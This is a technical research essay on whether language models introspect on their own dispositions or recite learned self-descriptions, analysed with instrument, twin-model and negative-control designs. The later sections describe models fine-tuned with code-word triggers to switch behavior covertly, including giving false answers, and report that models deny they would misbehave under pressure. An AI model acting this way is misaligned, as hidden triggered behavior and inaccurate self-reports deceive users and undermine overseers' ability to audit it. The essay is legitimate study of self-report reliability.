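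Researchers could do something similar with models by training on 10 choices for some agents and 200 for others, which would give a range of values for a. If c were the same for all agents, a plot of ab + c against a would have slope b and intercept c. But training on more choices would presumably also store a fuller description. The case that matters most is the one where c grows in proportion to a, say c = ka. The total effect is then a(b + k), and the plot is a line through zero with slope b + k. A larger b with no bypass would produce the same line, so the plot can't distinguish the two.

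### Comparing reports with the target and with behavior

The Wald ratio does not use the correlation between disposition and report, which differs between the two explanations. In the invented example, that correlation is 0.40 under learned self-description and 0.625 under runtime self-access, while the correlation between target and report is 0.50 under both. A stored description has errors separate from those in the behavior, whereas a live report follows the behavior even where the model has learned a weight wrongly. If Bourne's target weight for noise is 60 but the model learned 20, a stored description should tend toward 60 and a live report toward 20.

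In general, and with no shared priors, subtracting one correlation from the other gives

(b + ac) − (ab + c) = (1 − a)(b − c)

The difference is positive if the disposition affects the report more than the bypass does, and negative if it affects the report less. The imperfect fine-tuning helps this test. If the model had learned its target perfectly, a would be 1, the difference would be zero, and the two effects couldn't be told apart.

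Geneticists have used this kind of comparison for years to decide whether a gene affects a disease through an intermediate molecule or affects the molecule and the disease separately. *Challenges and novel approaches for investigating molecular mediation* sets out the four conditions of the causal inference test. The decisive condition is that the gene is no longer associated with the disease once the molecule is held constant. The equivalent condition for the models is that the target weights no longer help predict the reports once the learned weights are held constant.

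The published correlations let us calculate what each explanation implies for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. If there is only a bypass, the correlation between behavior and report is a times the correlation between target and report. For GPT-4o, a is 0.84, so the correlation between target and report would be 0.54 / 0.84, or about 0.64. If there is only self-access, it would be 0.84 × 0.54, or about 0.45.

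| Correlation of target with reported weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Implied by learned self-description | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Implied by runtime self-access | 0.45 | 0.44 |

Plunkett and colleagues do not give the correlation between the target weights and the reports. It cannot be deduced from the other two correlations, which for GPT-4o are compatible with any value from about 0 to 0.91. But they state that the code and data for all their experiments are public, and anyone with the target weights and reports could compute the correlation in a few minutes. Atkinson and colleagues plot it in their later replication with open models, but only as curves without the values.

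A weaker check needs no new data. Under pure learned self-description, reports can't correlate with behavior more closely than the target does, because even a report that matched the target perfectly would correlate with behavior only at a. For GPT-4o, a is 0.84, so a higher correlation between its reports and its behavior would have been hard to explain without self-access or shared priors. The actual correlation was 0.54. For GPT-4o-mini it was 0.50, with a at 0.87. Both correlations are well below the limit, so they are consistent with either learned self-description or self-access.

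### Priors can imitate self-access

Suppose Macbeth's target weight for ceiling height is −40, but the model keeps some of the preference for high ceilings it learned in pretraining, so his choices show a weight of −15. If that leftover preference also affects the report, the report may come out near −15 too. It would then be closer to the behavior than to the target, which would look like self-access. Random targets do not prevent this, because the leftover preference affects how far the model departs from the target.

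The base models' reports show roughly how large the problem is. For GPT-4o, they had a correlation of 0.10 with the learned weights, so the fine-tuned preferences may still partly reflect common sense. The correlation could also be due to chance, since values of 0.045 are typical with 500 random weights. If the fine-tuned model's report still contains half a unit of the base model's report, with both measured in standard deviations, priors add 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 to the correlation between behavior and report. Under learned self-description, the implied correlation between target and report then falls from 0.64 to (0.54 − 0.05) / 0.84 = 0.58, which is closer to the 0.45 for self-access but still 0.13 higher. For GPT-4o-mini, the shift is negligible because the base reports were unrelated to the learned weights.

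This is only partly reassuring, because a base model's reports are an imperfect measure of its preferences. When the fine-tuned models chose for agents who were not in the training data, and so could rely only on their native preferences, their reports correlated with their choices at 0.46 and 0.40. More of the native preferences could therefore have survived in the fine-tuned models' choices than the base models' reports indicate. It would be better to estimate the base models' weights from their own choices for the same 100 agents and hold those weights constant in the comparison.

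### Noise can hide self-access

The researchers couldn't observe the learned weights directly, so they estimated five weights for each agent from 50 choices between two options, which makes some error unavoidable. Errors in the reports do little harm, because they lower the reports' correlations with the target and with behavior in the same proportion, but errors in the estimated weights lower only the correlation with behavior.

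In the invented example, suppose that the model does have runtime self-access but the estimated weights correlate with the true ones at only 0.7. The correlation between behavior and report then falls from 0.625 to about 0.44. The correlation between target and report stays at 0.50, which is now the higher of the two, so the model appears to be reciting a stored description.

GPT-4o's 0.84 is open to the same doubt. The shortfall from 1 could come from imperfect learning of the target, imperfect measurement of what the model learned, or both. If it all comes from measurement, self-access implies a correlation between target and report of 0.54 / 0.84 = 0.64, the same figure as learned self-description. If it all comes from learning, self-access implies 0.45, so any value from 0.45 to 0.64 is compatible with self-access. The range is the same in the awkward case where one stored item underlies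 both the choices and the reports, because the choices are then an imperfect indication of that item.

Learned self-description implies 0.64 however noisy the estimates are. *The trouble with triples* (Gastonguay, Keele and Churchill, 2023) explains why in the genetic setting. In each simple causal model, a middle variable connects the other two, and the correlations fit the model's prediction only if researchers measure that variable without error. Under runtime self-access, the middle variable is the disposition, which is hard to measure. Under learned self-description, it is the training data, and the researchers know the target weights exactly because they drew them at random.

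Gastonguay and colleagues also simulated how often the comparison gives the right answer when all three variables contain error. With 200 observations, their method picked the correct one of three causal models about 62% of the time, and it never did better than 65%, even with 5,000 observations. When they also allowed the answer that both routes operate, the method chose it more often as the samples grew, in up to 88% of the largest simulated datasets, although only one route was ever present. Hemani, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Orienting the causal relationship between imprecisely measured traits using GWAS summary data*, found that larger samples can increase confidence in the wrong answer.

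Collecting more choices per agent would therefore help, but adding more fictional agents would not. Researchers could also measure the noise by estimating the weights separately from two halves of each agent's choices. If the two sets of estimates agreed closely, most of the gap between 0.84 and 1 would come from imperfect learning, and the comparison would be informative.

They would also need to fix a smaller problem. Multiplying all five of an agent's target weights by the same positive number changes none of its choices, so the training data contain no information about the weights' overall scale. Even a perfect learner could therefore reach a correlation of only about 0.98 with weights drawn in this way. Atkinson and colleagues avoid most of this problem by rescaling each agent's weights so that the largest is always 100 or −100.

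Priors and noise push the result in opposite directions. For GPT-4o, a correlation between target and report close to 0.45 would count strongly against pure learned self-description, if priors were controlled for. A correlation close to 0.64 would fit both explanations until someone measured the noise.

### Training the models to report more accurately

In their second experiment, Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned the models with instilled preferences again, using 50 examples, one for each of 50 agents, in which the answer to the report prompt was the agent's target weights. They then tested the models on the other 50 agents, repeated the procedure with the two halves swapped, and averaged the results. The correlation between learned and reported weights rose from 0.54 to 0.74 for GPT-4o and from 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini. They note that the best figure in research on people's reports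 of their own preference weights is about 0.80.

The examples can't have supplied the answers for the other agents, because every agent's weights were independent random numbers. The models must already have contained the information after the first round of training, so their earlier reports did not use all of it. This does not show what form the extra information took. The models could have stored a description of Bourne's tastes all along, with the new training making it easier to retrieve. In that case, the implied correlation between GPT-4o's target and its reports rose from 0.64 to 0.74 / 0.84 = 0.88. Alternatively, the models could have become better at reading their dispositions, with b rising from 0.54 to 0.74. Even the improved correlations are below the 0.84 and 0.87 that a pure bypass allows.

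Part of the gain might simply come from the model learning to give negative answers. Half of the target weights are negative, and a model asked how "heavily" it weighted something may tend to avoid negative numbers. Fifty examples would be more than enough to correct that.

The researchers chose to train the models to report the target weights, although the learned weights would have described the models' behavior more accurately. They worried that training on the learned weights would succeed merely by teaching the models to report their departures from the targets, which probably reflect common sense. This precaution against priors is sensible, but it also rewards a model for reporting the target wherever target and behavior differ, as a stored description would. Comparing the reports with target and behavior after this training would therefore be biased toward learned self-description,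 so the reports from the first experiment are better material for the test.

### Preferences that nobody instilled

The third experiment used 100 new agents who were not in the training data, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. The models made 100 choices for each agent, from which the researchers estimated the models' native weights. They then compared the models' reports of these weights before and after training on accurate reports, this time using all 100 original agents as examples. The correlation between native and reported weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

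This is the hardest of the three results to explain as a side effect of preference training. No fine-tuning example involved Valjean or his cereal, so the first round of training could not have stored a description of those weights, and the second could not have made one easier to retrieve. Yet what the models learned from the report examples helped them report preferences with a different origin. They may have learned to imagine a few choices and infer the weights from those, which would be self-simulation, a weak form of runtime self-access.

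But this experiment lacks the random assignment that made the others persuasive. The native weights have no randomly chosen target to serve as an instrument, so the experiment cannot rule out common sense as the source of accurate reports. The models learned in pretraining what people tend to want from breakfast cereal, and this knowledge probably shapes both their choices and their reports. The initial correlations of 0.46 and 0.40 could arise without self-access, and training might have raised them just by teaching the models to express ordinary tastes as numbers from −100 to 100. If so, a different model with the same general knowledge and the same practice at reporting should describe these weights about as well as the model that made the choices.

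## A second model trained on the same data, used as a negative-control exposure

Psychologists compared self-reports with outsiders' guesses long before language models existed. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which people read lists of words, some of which could sway their answers to later questions. The participants guessed which words had swayed them, and outside observers guessed which words would. The two groups' guesses agreed closely, but neither predicted the words' real effects. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that the participants had applied common-sense theories about what influences people, which the observers shared, instead of looking inward.

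A twin model, meaning a second model fine-tuned on the same data, can replace the observers. Its behavior is a negative-control exposure. For example, GPT-4o-mini's choice of a condo for Macbeth cannot affect GPT-4o's report of Macbeth's tastes, but the same training examples shaped both models. If GPT-4o's reports match GPT-4o-mini's behavior as well as they match GPT-4o's own, the shared data are enough to explain their accuracy. If they match GPT-4o's own behavior better, they depend on something that GPT-4o-mini lacks.

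### How closely the twin should match the report

Let B1 and R1 be the first model's disposition and report, and B2 the twin's disposition. With D for the training data, as before:

B1 = aD + u1

B2 = aD + u2

R1 = bB1 + cD + v1

Suppose for now that u1, u2 and v1 are unrelated to one another. The correlation between the first model's behavior and its report is then b + ac, as in the earlier table. The twin's behavior has no connection with the report except through the data, so its correlation with the report is a(ab + c). The invented example, in which a is 0.8, gives these values:

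| | Learned self-description | Runtime self-access | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| b (disposition to report) | 0 | 0.625 | 0.3125 |
| c (data straight to report) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Own behavior with report | 0.40 | 0.625 | 0.51 |
| Twin's behavior with report | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Subtracting the twin's correlation from the model's own gives

(b + ac) − a(ab + c) = b(1 − a²)

Here a² is the share of the variation in behavior that the data explain, so the gap is b times the unexplained share, or 0.625 × 0.36 = 0.225 under runtime self-access. The bypass, c, cancels out of this gap, but it does not cancel in the previous section's comparison of the report with the training target.

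Real twins may depart from their training data in similar ways. For example, both might partly keep a preference for high ceilings from pretraining. If the correlation between u1 and u2 is s, the gap shrinks to b(1 − a²)(1 − s). Raising s from 0 to 0.5 cuts the gap in the example from 0.225 to 0.11. If the twins behave identically, the gap is zero, even for a report that depends entirely on behavior. Researchers can correct for this without knowing a or s, because (1 − a²)(1 − s) equals 1 − r, where r is the correlation between the two models' behavior. Dividing the gap by 1 − r gives b. When s is 0 in the example, r is 0.64, so b is 0.225 / 0.36 = 0.625.

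Shared priors are a harder problem. Under learned self-description, priors that affect both behavior and report can raise their correlation from 0.40 to 0.625, as the first section showed. If the twin has the same priors, its correlation with the report also rises to 0.625, and the gap correctly stays at zero. But if the twin shares only half of this effect, its correlation rises to 0.51, leaving a false gap of 0.11. A model with real self-access produces the same numbers when s is 0.5. Researchers can't distinguish these two cases from the correlations alone, so they have to judge from how the models were made whether the twin shares the first model's priors.

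Noise distorts this comparison less than the comparison with the target, as long as it affects both models equally. If the estimated weights correlate with the true ones at 0.7 in each model, the two correlations under self-access fall from 0.625 and 0.40 to 0.44 and 0.28. The gap is smaller but still positive. Dividing the gap by 1 − r now gives 0.23, so noise makes self-access look weaker than it is.

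If an exposure and its negative control are measured with different amounts of error, their coefficients can differ even when neither has an effect. *Negative control exposure studies in the presence of measurement error* (Sanderson, Macdonald-Wallis and Davey Smith, 2017) discusses studies that use fathers as controls for mothers but collect both parents' data from the mother, who probably recalls the father's less accurately. In one of the paper's simulations, neither exposure had any effect, and confounding gave both the same coefficient of 0.14. Misclassifying 10% of the control's values lowered its coefficient to 0.09, which left an apparent effect of about 0.05 for the exposure. Sanderson and colleagues therefore don't use the difference to measure an effect's size, though they accept it as evidence that an effect exists. With twin models, an experimenter can fairly easily equalize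 measurement error by giving both models the same set of choices.

### GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini as twins

Plunkett and colleagues trained both models on the same random-preference choices, so each can serve as the other's negative control. This needs only the correlations between one model's reported weights and the other's learned weights, but the paper does not give them, and no later study seems to have computed them.

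We can calculate what each explanation predicts from the published figures. GPT-4o's reports correlate with its own behavior at 0.54, and GPT-4o-mini learned the target weights slightly better than GPT-4o did (0.87 against 0.84). Under pure learned self-description, GPT-4o's reports should match GPT-4o-mini's behavior slightly better than its own, at 0.54 × 0.87 / 0.84 = 0.56. Under pure self-access, they should match GPT-4o-mini's behavior at 0.54 times the correlation between the two models' behavior. If the models depart from the target in unrelated ways, that correlation is 0.84 × 0.87 = 0.73, and the prediction is 0.54 × 0.73 = 0.39.

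| Correlation with the twin's learned weights | GPT-4o's reports | GPT-4o-mini's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Implied by learned self-description | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Implied by runtime self-access | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Correlation with own learned weights, for comparison | 0.54 | 0.50 |

With 500 weights per model, chance would typically shift the gap by about 0.03, so a gap of 0.15 for GPT-4o would be hard to attribute to chance. Priors could produce part of it. By the previous section's estimate, they might add 0.05 to the correlation between GPT-4o's reports and its own behavior. If GPT-4o-mini shares none of those priors, removing their contribution lowers the first figure in the table from 0.56 to 0.51, still well above 0.39.

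Finding no gap would be harder to interpret. If both models had learned the targets almost perfectly, and the correlations fell short of 1 mostly because of error in estimating the weights, the models would have little behavior of their own to report. Self-access would then also imply a correlation of about 0.56 for GPT-4o. Researchers can check this by splitting each model's choices in half and estimating the weights separately from each half. If the weights from one half of GPT-4o's choices match those from the other half better than they match GPT-4o-mini's, the two models do behave differently.

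The original models that Plunkett's team used as controls complement the twin, since they share the first model's pretraining but not its preference data.

### Predicting oneself and predicting another model

Binder and colleagues had already tested for introspection with a second model in October 2024, using its reports rather than its behavior. They trained the second model on facts about the first and tested whether it could predict the first as well as the first predicted itself. For twins with the same training, the diagram gives the same pair of correlations for this version of the test.

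The researchers asked each model about a single answer it would give, such as what the second letter of its reply would be if it had to continue "Near the summits of Mount", or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model could not write out the reply first. They fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior, and fine-tuned a second model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behavior. They then tested both on six datasets not used in training.

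| Model to predict | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

The advantage appeared in both directions, so one model being more capable can't fully explain it. More data did not remove it. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama 70B leveled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points.

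The training examples recorded only each model's most likely answer, but on a task about naming animals, the self-trained Llama 70B could also predict roughly how often it would give different answers. Its average error fell from 23.0 to 8.7, while training GPT-4o to predict Llama reduced the error only to 21.3. Self-simulation explains this more easily than stored facts do, because the examples contained no frequencies to store, and a model that computes its own answer also computes how likely the alternatives are.

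In another experiment, the team took a GPT-4o model that had already learned to predict itself and changed its behavior by fine-tuning it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The new data included no questions about the model's own behavior. On new prompts where its behavior had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time. This suggests that the predictions did not come only from facts stored in the earlier training. But the new data could have changed the predictions directly as well as through the behavior. Binder's team argue that another model trained on the same data would probably not have changed in the same way, but the experiment did not include such a model.

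The successes were also narrow. The models had trouble predicting anything that required a longer response, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. They could not detect bias toward particular opinions in their own answers, and the training did not consistently help on broader tests of self-knowledge or on coordinating with copies of themselves. These limits also fit self-simulation, since a model may be able to compute one word internally but probably not a whole story. The results are therefore good evidence of access to single short answers, but much weaker evidence of access to dispositions such as a taste for risk.

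### Advantages that come from similarity

GPT-4o had seen Llama 70B's answers, but the two models come from different companies and had different pretraining, so they did not share priors. This means Binder's comparison only partly meets the shared-bias condition. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that a model is always more similar to itself than to any other model. It may therefore predict itself best without any special access.

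They tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters (adjustable weights), without any fine-tuning. For pairs of sentences that differed only slightly, they measured directly which sentence each model assigned a higher probability. They also asked each model which sentence was grammatical or better English. If the models introspect, each model's answers should match its own probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a very similar model. The models included near-ideal controls, such as versions of OLMo that differed only in the random numbers used to start training.

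A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of closely related models. The match was significantly worse only for models from different families, where the correlation was 0.03 lower. Even within one model, the correlation was never above 0.25. A second experiment on predicting the next word, which included meaningless sentences and random strings of words, also found no advantage for a model's own probabilities.

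Song and colleagues then adjusted for similarity, measured as the correlation between two models' probabilities, and looked for any remaining advantage for the model itself. This test is stricter than the twin calculation. Suppose a model's report depends only on its own behavior, and the correlation between the two is b. The report's correlation with another model's behavior is then b times the similarity between the models. The same formula gives b for the model itself, because its similarity with itself is 1. In the invented example, b is 0.625, so self-access gives a correlation of 0.40 at a similarity of 0.64 and 0.625 at a similarity of 1. Adjusting for similarity would remove this whole advantage, so finding none afterwards does not rule out self-access.

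But in the adjusted results, the models' answers matched their own probabilities less well than similarity predicted, by about 0.05 compared with other models in the same family or from different families. Learned self-description would produce this shortfall, but self-access alone would not. In the example, learned self-description gives 0.40 at both levels of similarity, so the model's own correlation is lower than the other models' results would predict. The evidence is still limited, because a single straight line may not suit such varied pairs of models, and there was no significant shortfall compared with the most closely related models. Those models may be too similar to be informative, since if b were 0.25 and two models' probabilities correlated at 0.95, the expected gap would be only 0.0125.

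Some of the same researchers reached a similar result for temperature, the randomness setting in Comșa and Shanahan's example of a model that judges its own text. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object that by Comșa and Shanahan's standard, a person could introspect on a fever by reading a thermometer. They propose that introspection must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

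They asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and then judge their own temperature. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. When other models saw the same prompts and sentences, their guesses were about as poor as the self-reports, as outsiders' guesses were in Nisbett and Wilson's study. None of the models did better than chance. Temperature is also an unpromising test of self-access, because software applies it after the network has computed its word probabilities, so a model can detect it only from the words that result.

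### Stronger and weaker comparisons in 2026

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found an advantage for self-prediction without fine-tuning. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks:

- predicting a particular word of the model's own response
- predicting its decision on an ethical dilemma before reasoning about it
- identifying which of five similar questions produced a given response
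- recovering a secret word from clues that another copy of the model wrote

On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021), but the other models had no training on the target's behavior, so they were much weaker controls than Binder's. The researchers also deliberately chose tasks on which different models give different answers. On such tasks, a model that assumed others would respond as it does would be right more often about itself, which could explain the result.

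One of their findings does not depend on other models. GPT-5.2's forecasts of its decisions on the dilemmas were closer to what it decided after reasoning than its immediate answers were. Naphade and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had access to its later behavior. But their study of the smaller Qwen3-32B suggests that asking for a forecast spreads the model's attention more widely over the prompt, so the model might just be considering the dilemma more carefully.

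*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used a properly trained twin and found no advantage. The researchers looked for odd behavior in ordinary conversations and tested which prompt changes removed it. For example, Google's Gemma model usually misstated the range of a random-number function whose inputs were named "max" and "min". Renaming them "a" and "b" reduced the errors from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30. The researchers turned such experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether a given edit would change the model's behavior.

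Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were then each trained on 23,944 questions about themselves, and a separate copy of each was trained on the same number of questions about the other model. On about 1,400 to 1,500 new questions about each target model, the other model trained on the target's behavior did as well as the target itself. All four trained models came close to or matched Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had only read the conversation.

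This is strong evidence that self-prediction can improve without self-access, but it does not settle whether self-access exists elsewhere. Karvonen and colleagues note that Belinda Li and colleagues found an advantage with the same two models on the narrower task of predicting whether removing a hint would change an answer. Binder's team had found no advantage on hint questions with GPT-4o and Llama 70B. Karvonen's team suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that it may need more training data to appear on their more varied questions. Self-simulation would also be much harder here than in Binder's main experiment, because the model would have to work out a long response to an altered prompt.

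*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) shows how agreement between models can hide a real difference. Ashuach and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model's answer to a question would be correct, some using that model's internal activity and others using a different model's. Across all questions, the model's own activity gave little or no advantage, but pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. On the questions where exactly one model was right, the model's own activity gave an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematical ones.

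The twin calculation predicts this when r is high, since the gap can come only from behavior the models do not share. The size of the 5% advantage is less meaningful because, on these questions, one model is right exactly when the other is wrong, so any sign of the other model's success points to the wrong answer. The classifiers also read the internal activity directly, so the result shows that a model contains information about itself but not that it can report that information.

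An observer can sometimes succeed without access to a model's internal activity, even on a task that seems to require it. In one kind of experiment, researchers label sentences according to a pattern in a model's internal activity, show the model a series of labeled sentences and ask it to label new ones. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers given the same number of examples did at least as well as the models using only the sentences' input embeddings, the fixed numerical codes for words that the network starts from.

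Singh's team found the same in a task where a false statement in the prompt conflicted with a fact the model remembered, and the model had to predict which of the two dominated its internal processing. Classifiers that saw only the names involved, such as "France" and "Rome", were about as accurate as the models or more accurate. On one measure for Gemma 3 27B, the classifiers scored 57% and the model scored 48%.

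A classifier's success does not prove that the models ignored their internal activity, but another experiment suggests that they could not use it. When the researchers made labels from an arbitrary pattern in the activity that had no clear relation to the sentences' meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would get by always giving the more common label.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) proposes a benchmark that would make such comparisons routine. In it, a self-report must beat three observers that see only the model's visible output: the same model without the state in question, a stronger open model and a trained classifier. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, concludes that privileged access is possible on some tasks but not reliable or universal, and the evidence so far fits that conclusion.

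### What a good twin should share

A good twin should share everything that could link the first model's behavior to its report, apart from self-access. That includes the fine-tuning data, the pretraining priors and any general habits in answering questions about oneself. It also has to behave differently enough from the first model for the test to detect an effect. These requirements conflict, because models with the same priors and data tend to behave alike.

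GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini have the right data but may have different priors, though this matters less because the targets are random. Two copies of one open model, fine-tuned on the same choices with different random seeds, would have the same priors. For Qwen3-32B, the later version of the model that Atkinson and colleagues trained, r would be about 0.92² = 0.85 if the two copies departed from the target in unrelated ways. With a correlation of 0.83 between choices and reports, the gap could be no larger than about 0.83 × 0.15 = 0.13. The gap would probably be smaller, because the copies would share many of their departures.

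Training less would allow more differences, but the less-trained version of that model could barely describe its preferences. Training many copies with different seeds would be better. Researchers could then test whether a copy that gives price more weight in its choices than the average copy does also reports giving it more weight. The average would represent what the copies share, including the data and the priors. Smaller Qwen3 models could serve as additional twins even though they described the instilled preferences poorly, because the test requires only their choices.

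A twin trained on the same data cannot share the accidents of the other model's training run. Suppose one such accident exaggerates Bourne's dislike of noise in one copy, affecting both his choices and the stored description of him. That copy's report will then match its own behavior better than it matches any twin's, even though the model produces the report from the stored description without drawing on the disposition itself. A better match to the model's own behavior can therefore show that a report contains information specific to that model, but that information could still have been stored during training.

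## Questions that current behavior cannot influence, used as negative-control outcomes

A comparison within a single model avoids this weakness of twin models. If a researcher could switch off Bourne's exaggerated dislike of noise, Bourne's self-report would still include the exaggeration if it came from a stored description, but not if it drew on the disposition.

This design keeps the real exposure, which is the model's own disposition, but replaces the outcome. The researcher compares the self-report with another answer from the same model.

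### What makes a valid control question

The active disposition must have no effect on the control answer, and the training data must be able to shift that answer just as they shift the self-report. The question "What is the capital of Peru?" meets only the first condition. A model's answer does not depend on its risk preference, but fine-tuning on lotteries would not change the answer either, so the question cannot help detect a stored description.

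Let W be the control answer, which the data affect with strength g. In the notation of the earlier diagram:

W = gD + w

If priors play no part, the disposition correlates with this answer at ag, compared with b + ac for the self-report. The difference is

(b + ac) − ag = b + a(c − g)

The difference between the two correlations equals b only if the data affect both answers equally, so that c = g. Take the invented case of learned self-description, with a = 0.8, b = 0 and c = 0.5. If g is also 0.5, both correlations are 0.40 and the difference is correctly zero. If g is only 0.3, the control correlation is 0.24, and the difference of 0.16 looks like self-access. Penning de Vries and Groenwold consider the assumption of equal bias restrictive and probably unrealistic, especially when the two outcomes have different scales. Researchers should at least use the same rating scale for both questions.

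One candidate is a question about someone else, such as what another company's assistant would choose. The model's own disposition should not affect the answer, but it will if the model uses what it would choose itself to predict the other assistant's choice.

The other candidate is a self-report made while the disposition is switched off. Fine-tuning can tie a behavior to a trigger, such as a code word, so that the model behaves normally when the trigger is absent. A self-report made without the trigger is the counterpart of deaths outside the influenza season. Leaving out the code word changes neither the training data nor the weights, whereas Vaugrante and colleagues also changed the training data when they reduced a disposition by retraining.

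### A worked example

Suppose researchers fine-tune a model to choose risky lotteries when a prompt begins with a code word, and to choose as before otherwise. They ask the model, in separate conversations with and without the code word, how risk-seeking it is right now and how risk-seeking another company's assistant is. In this invented example, every answer before fine-tuning was 40 on a scale from 0 to 100.

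| | Self, on | Self, off | Other, on | Other, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned self-description | 70 | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| Runtime self-access | 70 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Runtime self-access, and the model judges others by itself | 70 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Learned descriptions that the model retrieves only with the code word | 70 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

If the model's self-reports come from ordinary learned self-description, fine-tuning has stored a description of the model and a weaker description of assistants in general, and the code word affects neither. If they come from runtime self-access, only the self-report made with the code word rises.

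With the disposition on, the values for self and other are 70 and 60 in both the first and third rows, although the model has self-access only in the third. Leaving out the code word distinguishes these two rows, but not the third from the fourth, which match in all four numbers. In the fourth row, the code word switches on the stored descriptions as well as the disposition, so the self-report falls without the code word even though the model never accessed its disposition.

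The wording of the question can cause the opposite error. If researchers ask whether the model is *ever* risk-seeking, a model with self-access might correctly answer 70 even when the code word is absent, perhaps by working out what it would do if the word appeared, so its self-reports would look like those in the first row.

The question about the other assistant also helps with a simpler problem, which is that the code word might make the model rate everything as riskier. That would raise both answers, and subtracting the rise in the answer about the other assistant from the rise in the model's answer about itself would remove this shared effect.

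### Asking about other assistants

Blandfort and Pawar studied ordinary models with no implanted disposition and found that questions about "you" predicted a model's behavior no better than questions about AI agents in general. Other models' answers about *themselves* predicted the model's behavior better still, with a correlation of 0.35, compared with 0.24 for its own answers.

They also ran a test close to the subtraction above. For six of the models, they took the difference between the answer about the model itself and the answer about AI in general. This difference did not track how far the model's behavior departed from the average of the others. The correlations were −0.03 and 0.05 for two wordings that included the exact test items, and −0.02 and 0.02 for two that only described the situation. All four intervals included zero.

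This counts against self-access only if the answers about AI in general were valid controls, and there is some evidence that they were not. In another experiment, the six models read questions from a knowledge test and predicted how well each model, identified by name, would score in each subject. Their predictions for another model had a correlation of 0.21 with that model's scores and 0.28 with their own scores. Blandfort and Pawar think that reading a question engages the model's own way of answering it, which then affects the prediction, whichever model it is about. The third row of the table describes this failure.

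They looked for the same leak in the general question by rewriting the instructions without the word "you". The correlations with behavior were then 0.37 for the self version and 0.38 for the general one, and they concluded that there was no self-simulation. But the test items stayed the same, so a model could still have worked out its own answer to each. Removing the items leaves less to simulate, but the two versions then predicted behavior so poorly (0.07 and 0.06) that their similarity means little.

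The data also seem to shift the two kinds of answer unequally. On harmful behaviors, models that saw only a description of the situation estimated their own rate at an average of 15 percentage points below a generic agent's. This shift was not uniform, so it could affect the correlations. On a test of misuse under pressure, every model denied that it would ever misbehave but gave graded answers about AI in general. A constant denial can't correlate with anything, so the self-report may do worse than its control for reasons unrelated to self-access.

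Šekrst shows how training text can separate talk about oneself from talk about others. Šekrst tested small open models on forty items at 66 points during pretraining, and tested one of them, OLMo 2, again after each later stage of training. Šekrst also counted phrases in the training text. "As an AI language model" occurs about 0.28 times per billion tokens in a close substitute for OLMo 2's pretraining text and about 2,664 times per billion in the dialogues used for its first stage of fine-tuning.

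One group of items compared sentences such as "I feel anxious today" and "You feel anxious today". At the end of pretraining, OLMo 2 gave the first kind slightly higher probability, by 0.15 in average log probability. After the first stage of fine-tuning it gave the second kind higher probability by 0.36, and after the later stages by 0.21 and 0.22. Šekrst draws no conclusion about the cause of this reversal. The fine-tuning dialogues contain relatively fewer first-person sentences of this type than the pretraining text, which could explain the reversal, but among the seven items Šekrst could check individually, the change in the text did not predict the change in the model (r = −0.38, with the wrong sign).

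The self-other gap reversed during a stage of training that did not target any internal state. If ordinary fine-tuning can reverse the gap, then the gap is weak evidence of self-access unless researchers know how the training text affected both sides of it. However, the probability of a sentence is not a self-report, and a model with one billion parameters may be a poor guide to larger ones.

### Asking while the disposition is off

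Studies of hidden behaviors provide the closest evidence on self-reports made without a trigger. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, fine-tuned models on 150 prompts that began with a rare code word and were answered in French, mixed with 350 ordinary English examples. They then asked each model 100 general questions that left out the code word, such as whether there was anything unusual about how it responds. The model answered each question five times, and the question was counted as a hit if at least one answer described the behavior.

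| Model and behavior | Share of questions with a hit |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, switches to French (one version) | 0.27 |
| Gemma-4-12B, switches to French | 0.17 |
| Gemma-4-12B, answers in the format of a computer terminal | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-12B, phrases answers as requests for cooperation | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-12B, gives false answers | 0.39 |

The French results fit the models relying on a stored description, since they sometimes reported the behavior when it was inactive. The results also fit the models knowing they have a standing tendency, because a question about what is unusual in a model's responses covers more than the present moment. Some multilingual models might mention switching languages even without that training, so the rates need to be compared with those of the same models before fine-tuning.

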